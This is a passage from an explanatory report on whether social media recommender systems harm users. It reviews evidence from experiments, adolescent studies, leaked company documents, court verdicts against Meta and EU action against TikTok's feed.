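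Allcott and colleagues use a definition of addiction that requires only habit formation and self-control problems, and they measured both. Economists have used the same approach to study smoking and alcohol. Allcott and colleagues accept that the main American manual of mental disorders does not list social media addiction, but they point out that it does list gambling disorder, so an addiction need not involve a drug.

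By that definition the word is accurate, but most readers will take it to mean something more severe. The finding that people would choose to use these apps less does not depend on the label. Masnick's alternative, habit, is incomplete because habit alone does not explain why people would pay for a tool that locks them out of their own apps. "Unwanted use" describes the finding without implying an illness.

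Recommender designers would find it more useful to distinguish engaging features from addictive ones. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. Longer sessions alone are not evidence that a ranking is addictive, but a platform could test for this by giving random groups different feeds and then offering everyone a time limit for the following week. If people with the personalised feed set stricter limits relative to the time they spend, that would be evidence that the ranking makes self-control harder.

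### Staying because everyone else does

Even people with perfect self-control may use a platform they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, with students assuming that the other participants at their university had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students to leave together.

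Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers determined which real offers they might get. The table, from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), shows the average value that users placed on four weeks of each platform.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| This student leaves after others have also had an offer | $39 | $37 |
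| All participating students leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore need to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. Both can be true because going without TikTok is worse when other people have it. In the paper's formula, the value of having a product equals the value of its existence minus the value of being without it while others use it. For TikTok, $55 = −$24 − (−$79). The average user would be $79 worse off as the only student without TikTok than in a world where nobody had it. Using TikTok recovers $55 of that loss, which is why people stay.

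Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for a collective exit, as would 46% of Instagram users. When asked why they still used the platforms, those who wanted them gone most often cited fear of missing out. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people value for reasons other than their friends' presence. Students placed a large positive value on having these apps exist, so the method does not produce negative values for every digital product.

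The figures for TikTok are less certain than they look. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60% put a negative price on it. Just over half of the students who began the TikTok survey, and slightly under half of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers think their method understates the trap, because students knew that some people on campus would keep their accounts.

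Donaldson (2026) points out in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* that platforms don't need to addict anyone if they can make leaving worse than staying. This trap and the self-control problem are separate reasons not to infer benefit from use. People with a self-control problem use a product more than they planned to, whereas trapped users make a sensible choice between two options that are both worse than a world without the product. The earlier argument from retention seemed to guarantee that users do at least as well as they would elsewhere. The trap weakens that guarantee, because the platform's popularity has made the alternatives worse.

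When people quit Facebook for five weeks in a trial, nearly all their friends stayed, so they missed out on what happened there. Their mood improved, but it might have improved more if everyone had left together.

A better ranking would not necessarily free anyone from such a trap, and might make it harder to escape by making the platform more attractive to others. But some design choices affect it directly. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies gain from making life worse for people who do not use their products. The researchers favour restricting features, including features of algorithms, that make people more afraid of being left out.

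### What studies of adolescents find on average

None of these experiments included anyone under 18, although most of the public argument is about teenagers. Research on that age group consists mainly of surveys, some of which follow the same children for years.

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent review, combined 153 studies that followed children over time. Children who used more social media tended to have more depressive symptoms later, with a correlation of 0.09. If both measures follow bell curves, this means about 53% of heavier users have above-average symptoms, compared with 47% of lighter users. Correlations with substance use (0.14) and problematic internet use (0.21) were higher.

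Two details make it hard to infer causation. Only about a fifth of the results were adjusted for how the children were doing at the start, so many of them might reflect unhappy children using social media more, rather than an effect of social media. The link with depression also weakened with time, from 0.12 within a year to 0.03 after more than three years. Lasting damage would probably not fade so quickly. The decline might instead reflect a short-lived effect, or a bad year that led a child both to feel low and to scroll more.

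A small correlation can still represent many children. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti et al., 2026) surveyed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne every year. It compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, adjusting for other differences between them. A year later, about six more in every 100 of the heavier users had high depressive symptoms than of the lighter users. Among girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was about 11 in 100, with a plausible range of 3 to 19.

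### Why researchers disagree about the harm

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that these harms are serious and widespread. They describe their argument as "the case for the prosecution" and ask readers to judge it as a civil jury would, by whether harm is more likely than not. In their view, wrongly treating social media as dangerous would do little more than make children wait until they are 16 to use it, while the opposite mistake could leave millions with mental illness.

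Haidt and Rausch's main statistical complaint is that other researchers obscure the effect by averaging different outcomes together. A widely cited review of 226 studies found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a broad measure of well-being, but correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Haidt and Rausch also point to a British study in which 14-year-olds who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. They also count harms that can be shown without measuring mood, such as sexual extortion and bullying.

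The psychologist Christopher Ferguson thinks the effect is negligible. Responding to Teague and colleagues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, he says screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of the differences in mental health, a figure that comes from squaring the correlation (0.09² = 0.008). He suspects that even this is too high, because many of the studies ignored family problems and children's earlier difficulties. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, thinks the review provides evidence that harm may be occurring, which justifies protecting children, but does not prove that social media causes it.

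Trials that asked people to cut down on social media should settle more of the dispute than surveys can, but the two sides interpret the trials differently too. According to Haidt and Rausch, Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Other researchers split the same experiments by length. People felt worse in experiments shorter than a week (−0.175) and better in longer ones (+0.156), perhaps because the first days without social media resemble withdrawal. Ferguson's average is nearly identical to the 0.09 from the 2018 Facebook trial, so part of the dispute is about how to describe an effect of that size.

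Haidt and Rausch prefer a review of 32 trials, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations. That is about five times the reduction from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial and seven times the reduction from leaving Instagram. The smaller trials may have found a larger effect because they restricted several platforms at once, or because they included distressed young people. But they averaged only about 170 participants each, and small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. The larger number seems a less reliable guide to what most users would gain.

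Splitting the data by sex, age and outcome is reasonable if researchers choose the groups in advance, but it can mislead if they try many splits and report the worst result. The concern about girls in early adolescence also appears in independent work, including the Melbourne study, and the Instagram result for young women is consistent with it. This evidence makes the concern more credible than a single subgroup finding would.

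### What the newest reviews conclude

*Social media use and adolescent mental health* (2026), an overview of 72 reviews published between 2021 and 2025, may explain why the findings look so inconsistent. It reports weak and mixed associations between general use and poor mental health, but consistent links for "problematic" use. Many studies of general use were too small to detect a weak effect, so their null results are only weak evidence that no effect exists. The link with problematic use requires careful interpretation, because questionnaires about it often ask whether people use their phones to escape anxiety or lose sleep over them. Someone who is already anxious will therefore score higher on measures of both problematic use and poor mental health.

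Reviewers also choose different evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on adolescents and social media and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Comparisons between countries suggest that social media alone does not explain the fall in young people's happiness. Young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) report in *Executive summary*, the opening chapter of the annual World Happiness Report, that young people's happiness elsewhere has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch cite school surveys in which 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries between 2015 and 2018. These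 findings are compatible, since adults' happiness may also have fallen and the periods differ.

Other parts of a child's life seem to matter more than social media. In the same school surveys, the gap in life satisfaction between pupils with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was about six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media (World Happiness Report, 2026). The Happier Lives Institute (2026), which researches ways to improve well-being, notes that most of the report's evidence is correlational, so differences in belonging or social media use may not have caused these gaps.

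Social media probably worsens some adolescents' mental health, and early adolescence is the most likely period of risk. The average effect is small, and its size is uncertain. Orben co-leads a randomised trial of reduced use in Bradford, England, that should provide better evidence than another survey would.

### Evidence on personalised feeds and mood

Nearly all of this research measures hours of use. An hour messaging friends counts the same as an hour watching recommended videos, so even proof that social media affects well-being would not show that its recommendations cause the effect.

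A Russian news report, *Ученые объяснили феномен ухудшения настроения из-за алгоритмов социальных сетей* ("Scientists have explained how social media algorithms worsen mood"; Bayushkina, 2026), describes a study in which people with more pronounced depressive symptoms more often saw negative content about relationships in their feeds. Their brains also responded to this content differently than to ordinary popular videos. The report concludes that recommendations may intensify a low mood as well as reflect it.

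The first finding fits a narrowing loop, in which someone lingers on sad videos and the feed shows them more. But it would also appear if people searched for such videos or followed accounts that post them. A painful break-up could make a person both depressed and interested in videos about break-ups, without any influence from the recommender. A different brain response also does not show that anyone felt worse afterwards. The study gives a reason to investigate personalisation, but does not separate its effects from those of users' own choices.

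Researchers can isolate the recommender's effect on a feed by using accounts that pose as teenagers. If two such accounts behave identically except that one pauses on sad videos, any later difference between their feeds must come from the recommender or from chance. The counterfactual bots used on YouTube could also start from a real teenager's viewing history, but neither method measures mood.

To link the feed to mood, researchers would have to randomly assign similar users to a personalised or less personalised feed without changing their accounts or friends. The X experiment came close, but it studied adults on a mostly text-based platform. No comparable experiment exists for teenagers watching short videos, where concern is greatest.

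New York's SAFE for Kids Act might provide the next best evidence. As Allcott and colleagues describe it, the law bars platforms from giving under-18s algorithmically curated feeds without a parent's consent. Unlike a ban on accounts, it removes the ranking but leaves the network in place, and it does this for whole groups of friends at once. If platforms comply and few parents consent, researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in similar states before and after the law takes effect.

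## Company records, court cases and regulators' findings

Companies hold much of the evidence that outside researchers lack, because they can change a feed for millions of people and record what happens. Leaks, lawsuits and official investigations have made some of this evidence public.

### How companies change a ranking

The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues describes how large companies had already changed their recommenders in response to problems. Typically, someone identifies a problem and names it, such as "clickbait". The company then develops a way to measure it, usually by having people label examples and training a model to recognise more of them, and uses the measure to adjust the ranking.

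A company can make the adjustment by training the recommender to predict the new measure, or by moving and removing items as it assembles each feed. It can also track the measure while testing new versions of the system, and launch the versions that improve the measure. In that case the scoring formula may contain no term for clickbait, so anyone reading published code, such as X's, could miss an aim that shaped the code.

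Early recommenders often ranked items by predicted clicks, which rewarded misleading headlines. Companies including Yahoo and Facebook began to count *dwell time*, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the recommendations. In an invented example, a misleading headline gets 20 clicks per 100 views and holds each reader for 5 seconds, while an accurate one gets 8 clicks and holds each reader for 60. The misleading headline ranks higher by clicks, but it produces only 1 second of reading per view, compared with 4.8 seconds for the accurate one.

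Dwell time favours long articles over short ones that answer the reader's question. Most large systems moved on to classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues report that these classifiers worked better than hand-made measures, and attribute this to more human feedback and a more flexible model.

Clickbait is an easy case because hardly anyone wants it. People disagree about what counts as hateful or misleading, and classifiers for such material can be biased by race and gender. Positive aims need even more definition. Spotify, for example, has called a playlist "fair" if it includes artists at different levels of popularity. This is easy to measure, but an artist could appear on many fair playlists and still earn very little.

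### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had linked contact with other people to well-being, whereas passively reading and watching might be less good for users. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company measured meaningful contact by comments, reactions and reshares. Stray and colleagues call this measure "an explicit proxy for well-being".

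Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, copied thousands of internal documents. *The Wall Street Journal* used them in September 2021 to report how many points Facebook gave each type of interaction. A like was worth 1, an emoji reaction 5 and a "significant" comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. A significant comment could count for as much as 30 likes even if it was abusive.

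According to the *Journal*, Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that political parties were adapting to the ranking. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is rare evidence of how creators respond to a ranking, which none of the experiments on individual feeds could test. But it is the party's own estimate, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning.

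*The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that Facebook's ranking had counted an angry reaction as five likes until 2018, when the company cut this to four. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, and in September 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This supports premise 5, that companies could build better recommenders at a bearable cost, although the public has only the newspaper's account of the results.

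Other fixes met more resistance. In 2020 notes quoted by the *Journal*, an employee wrote that Zuckerberg would not extend one successful change if it materially reduced Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions. Facebook was now protecting a measure it had introduced two years earlier as a proxy for well-being.

In October 2021 Zuckerberg called it illogical to claim that the company pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear beside such content. He also pointed out that the 2018 change had reduced the time people spent on Facebook. These points reasonably answer the accusation about motive, but they do not show that the change helped users. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform harms its users while trying to maximise their welfare.

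Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had published no information about outcomes. The leaked documents are not a substitute for that information. They are good evidence of what staff measured and warned about, but Haugen chose which to copy and journalists chose which to quote. They also contain arguments between employees, so a warning in a memo may be one person's view rather than the company's conclusion.

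### Facebook's role in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. They called the company's response slow and ineffective. BSR, a consultancy Facebook had hired to assess its effect on human rights, concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

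These reports establish that people used Facebook for incitement and that the company moderated the platform badly, but they establish less about the role of its recommender system. Myanmar's military secretly ran popular pages that posed as celebrity fan sites, and posts from those pages would have reached a large audience even in a chronological feed.

Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's ranking had actively spread the hatred. Some of its most direct evidence comes from a 2020 internal document about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came from people who were watching something else when Facebook suggested it. This shows that recommendation can supply most of the audience for such a video, though it cannot show how much of the incitement in 2017 spread this way or how much violence a different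 ranking would have prevented.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At the inquest in 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, examined what she had seen online. In the last six months of her life, she saved, liked or shared 16,300 Instagram posts. About 2,100 of them (13%), or between 11 and 12 a day, concerned suicide, self-harm or depression.

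Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes led to binges of this material, some of it selected for her without her asking. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content", and that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

The inquest is stronger evidence about recommendation than the reports on Myanmar, because it examined one person's accounts and found that systems had supplied some material she had not requested. But a more than minimal contribution may still be well short of the main cause, and English inquests do not decide liability. The 2,100 posts are ones she interacted with, so they do not show how many the ranking chose or how many similar posts she scrolled past. One death also cannot show how often this happens.

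TikTok may hold better evidence on that last question. Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old, died in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, that found Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Withholding them from teenagers raises an obvious ethical objection. But if TikTok assigned people to the group at random and recorded more than their viewing, it could compare millions of users with and without the changes, which no outside study has come close to doing.

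### Instagram's research on teenagers

The best-known of Haugen's documents is a 2019 slide stating that Instagram makes body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covers only girls who said they already had such issues, and it is based on whether they thought Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook pointed out in September 2021 that the survey covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On the other 11, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

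Both descriptions are accurate, but neither establishes whether Instagram harms girls. People are often wrong about what causes their moods, and the survey had no comparison group. The questions also covered the whole app, so a girl comparing herself with her friends' photographs would have counted the same as one watching recommended dieting videos. The research did give the company reason to investigate body image further.

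New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2022 Meta presentation which found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at hours when they should probably have been asleep. These figures are based on behaviour rather than opinion, so they are more informative about how many teenagers might need help than the 2019 survey, although behaviour associated with problematic use is not a diagnosis.

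Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, quotes a 2017 email in which Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, wrote that 1.3% of Americans spending 30 hours or more a week on the app "sounds like a lot". The researcher who had produced the figure replied that it was a judgement call whether so many people justified a response. Lubin, who testified as an expert witness for New Mexico, argues that studies of typical users miss harm that falls mainly on a small minority.

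In the 2020 trial, leaving Instagram improved people's emotional state by an average of 0.041 standard deviations. Everyone could have gained a little, or 2% of users could have gained two standard deviations each and the rest nothing. Heavy use alone does not show that the harm is concentrated in a few users, since some heavy users may be content. Researchers would need to follow the heaviest users separately, and could identify them from Meta's data.

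### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

Two American juries found against Meta in the same week of March 2026. New Mexico had sued the company under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The jury there found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

The judge told jurors to count people under 18 who had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had been, so the 75,000 is not a count of injured children. For comparison, about 180,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in New Mexico in an average month between 2018 and 2024. The verdict establishes that Meta misled young users about risks, but does not isolate the effect of Meta's ranking on them. In a response quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*,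 Meta said it is clear about how difficult it is to identify and remove bad actors and harmful content.

The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing addictive products, and awarded her a total of $6 million. Meta had blamed her difficult home life. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge let the verdict stand in June. An appeal followed in July.

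This case dealt more directly with design, but the design at issue included endless scrolling and notifications as well as recommendations. A civil jury also decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence each side's lawyers chose to present. The verdict is relevant to premise 6, on companies' responsibility for avoidable harm, because the jury held two companies responsible for one person's injury. It is weak evidence about average effects, and the small average effects in the well-being trials do not rule out that this woman was badly harmed.

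### What the New Mexico judge found and refused to order

New Mexico also asked the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, to declare Meta's platforms a public nuisance, a legal term for something that damages a community's health or safety. He did so on 6 August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million over five years, mostly for treatment.

According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, the judge relied on estimates by Zachary Ward, an expert for the state. Ward used a survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. This group included 26% of the children with symptoms of depression. Meta's expert criticised the analysis but did not persuade the judge.

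Ward's estimate looks high compared with the research on adolescents. Suppose the correlation of 0.09 that Teague and colleagues found between social media use and later depressive symptoms is entirely causal, and half of children are heavier users. Heavier use would then explain about 6% to 11% of cases, depending on how severe symptoms must be to count. Ward's comparison was with a world without any social media, which should give a larger number, but the gap is large enough to call for caution. Biedscheid himself reduced the payment to reflect the part played by Snapchat, TikTok and other platforms.

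New Mexico's First Judicial District Court quotes a June 2019 test in which Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse, were teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, even if the interest is little girls.

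Here the system may have predicted its user's interests correctly, but the harm fell on the people it recommended. Asking the user what they prefer would not help. The example strongly supports defining recommender alignment to include people other than the user, as Stray and colleagues do.

Biedscheid barred Meta from recommending accounts of under-18s to adults who are not connected to them. The order also requires Meta to hide like counts by default, stop most notifications at night and during school, and limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about 21 hours a week.

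The judge refused to order any change to how Meta ranks content, or to ban infinite scroll and autoplay. PPC Land reports three main reasons:

- The state's proposals for the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".
- Changing how Meta displays content would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.
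- Other companies use the same features, so restricting only Meta could damage its business. Biedscheid thought such rules were a matter for legislatures, as Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, also reports.

Before courts can make recommenders serve human values, somebody has to define a test for whether a feed is good for people. Without one, a judge can still check specific facts, such as whether Meta sent a notification at midnight. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggest that tests are possible for narrow aims, such as reducing insults.

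Judge Biedscheid left out WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, because it does not recommend content or people. This suggests that recommendation was central to the finding of nuisance, although the judge left most of Meta's recommendation unchanged. The order applies only in New Mexico. PBS reports that Meta has no deadline for making the changes and plans to appeal.

### Meta's settlement with 47 states

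Other states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Just over a week into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, but not with Florida, New Mexico or Texas. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion of this is guaranteed. Meta will owe roughly another $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. Other reports put the total nearer $18 billion, which Scientific American divides into $12.7 billion and a conditional $5.3 billion.

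The table shows the main changes for users under 18 and is based mostly on *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026).

| Term | Stricter version if rivals agree | Changes the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day, unless a parent allows more | One hour | No |
| No use from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No |
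| No notifications at night or during school hours | – | No |
| Like counts hidden | – | No |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | – | No |
| Option to turn off autoplay | – | No |
| Option of a feed that is not personalised | – | Only for those who choose it |

Meta also has to estimate users' ages more accurately and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Infinite scroll remains, and the personalised feed is still the default. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the alternative as a setting that teenagers can change. Very few people use most recommender controls, so this term may affect few feeds.

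The time limit could influence the ranking indirectly. If teenagers have to stop after two hours, Meta gains nothing from showing them content that would keep them scrolling longer, though it still gains from getting more teenagers to use the full two hours. The limit mainly restrains the heaviest users, which fits Lubin's account of where the harm lies. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, so the limit would cut their use by at least 170 minutes.

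Meta (2026) says the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. The company has an interest in saying so, but the evidence supports the claim. When adults left Instagram for six weeks in the 2020 trial, they shifted all of that time to other apps.

Some critics object that the settlement relies too much on parents. In the Los Angeles trial, according to Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*, the plaintiff's lawyer cited an internal Meta study called Project MYST. The lawyer said it found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that parental controls made little difference. That summary comes from a lawyer arguing against Meta. The new limits are also stronger than ordinary parental controls because they apply unless a parent lifts them, though they would not protect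 a child whose parents do so when the child objects.

An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data will check compliance and report to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that most obligations last ten years and that the public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the underlying data. If so, most researchers will not have access to the best source of evidence on these changes, although the settlement also funds a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online.

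PPC Land (2026) reports that the court has approved the agreement, so its deadlines are now in effect. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The size of the payment is not a measure of the harm, since a company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose more documents, or because its rivals might then face the same limits. EPIC, a privacy organisation, notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

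### Whether the lawsuits threaten lawful speech

Masnick, who also criticised the word "addiction", argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that people should be alarmed by the March verdicts. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every video shows paint drying. He says nobody would be addicted or harmed. He concludes that the features matter only because of the content they deliver, so suing over design is a way of suing over speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom he quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory", because a social media service consists of other people's posts and choices about how to present them.

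If every choice about how to order posts can lead to a lawsuit, Section 230 protects very little. Even a small forum that puts the newest posts first has made such a choice, and it cannot afford a seven-week trial. To avoid one, it might remove lawful discussions of depression that some of its members find helpful.

New Mexico sued Meta for deceptive and unfair conduct in designing and maintaining its products. The complaint deliberately did not treat Meta as a publisher, the New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a presentation to state legislators. Several courts have accepted similar reasoning. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not block such claims against Meta, and a federal judge in California found in August that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech.

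The answer works well for deception but less well for ranking. A company's false statements about safety are its own, whatever its users have posted. Masnick's example proves that the harm requires harmful content, but not that design adds nothing to the harm. Piccardi and colleagues changed how angry people felt largely by moving polarising posts down their feeds, without altering the text of the posts.

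But editors also choose what goes first, so Goldman could accept that experiment and still regard the ranking as protected. Whether a ranking causes harm is a separate question from whether a government may regulate it. Biedscheid's ruling reflects this distinction. It held Meta liable for the effects of its platforms but left the ranking of content alone. The New Mexico attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limit what the state can do to protect children, according to the radio station KANW (2026).

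### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms of service the main factors that determine their recommendations, and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Every year, these platforms must assess whether their systems create serious risks, including to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

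The Act makes each company look for the harm its own systems might do, but doesn't define a good ranking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then judge whether the company looked hard enough and responded adequately. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll and a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, which covered infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommender systems. It also made one against TikTok over the protection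 of minors' accounts.

The case most relevant to recommender alignment came on 6 November, when the European Commission objected to TikTok's engagement-based ranking. Officials believed it was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere, Martin reports. They deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". They argue that one such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the system recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, creating a loop that narrows what the user sees.

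EU investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms cannot learn to pass the tests without fixing the problem. This secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the result. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

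The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want, replacing revealed preferences with stated ones. This should help people who watch sad videos but wish they saw fewer. People with eating disorders are among those the Commission most wants to protect, but the change may not help those who ask for dieting videos.

The KIDS Act, a bill the Commission proposed in September, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. In the worked example of the tutorial and the insult, a platform could meet that requirement by adding a survey prediction with a weight of 0.1. The tutorial would then score 0.37 and the insult 0.77, so the insult would still rank higher. To have an effect, the final law would need to set a minimum weight for the other signals or require tests of the resulting feeds.

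### Australia's proposed opt-out

Australia has barred under-16s from major social media platforms since December 2025. For everyone else, the government is proposing a plan called "my feed, my way". According to AFP, the plan would require platforms to let people opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see posts from friends, family and pages they follow. The government would not have to define a good ranking or decide which lawful posts deserve less exposure.

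Few people may use the option to switch off personalised recommendations. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would do so if they could. That is close to the 24% of participants in the X experiment who had already chosen the chronological feed, although the experiment's participants were not a random sample of X's users.

Users who do switch to a chronological feed may also gain less than they expect. The X experiment suggests that they will still see posts from accounts the ranking led them to follow, and Facebook's chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources. An opt-out might work better if it also showed users which accounts they had followed on the platform's recommendation and let them unfollow them all at once.

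## Whose values a recommender system should follow

A company that programs "human values" into a feed has to choose among them, because people disagree about what matters. Stray and colleagues (2021) accept that there is no single definition of value for recommenders to follow, partly because people's politics differ and partly because value depends on context. They add that the way companies currently find problems favours the moral views of the system's designers.

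Researchers, regulators and platform builders have put forward at least five alternatives. A recommender could follow what each user would want on reflection, or use whatever ranking the user picks. It could serve democratic values, reflect a bargain among everyone it affects, or just avoid serious harm. These alternatives often lead to the same recommendations, so a case where they differ is useful for comparing them.

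Suppose that Ana opens furious political posts most evenings but has told the platform she wants fewer of them. Her country votes in three weeks. Tonight, three posts compete for the top of her feed:

- an insult aimed at people who vote for the party she opposes
- an angry but accurate post by a woman whose village has just lost its polling station
- an indignant post that gives the wrong date for the election

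Engagement-based ranking would show Ana all three, because she would probably open all three.

### What Ana would want on reflection

The best reason to consider more than Ana's behaviour is that it has too many possible explanations. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) lists six explanations for why a person might stop scrolling to watch a video for twelve seconds. For example, the person may have enjoyed it, thought it a waste of time, "hate-watched" it, or paused to talk to their spouse. Brown, a philosopher, relies on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to watch a video, and second-order desires, which are about what one wants to want. On this view, people are less able to be themselves when their feeds keep drawing them into things they would rather not want.

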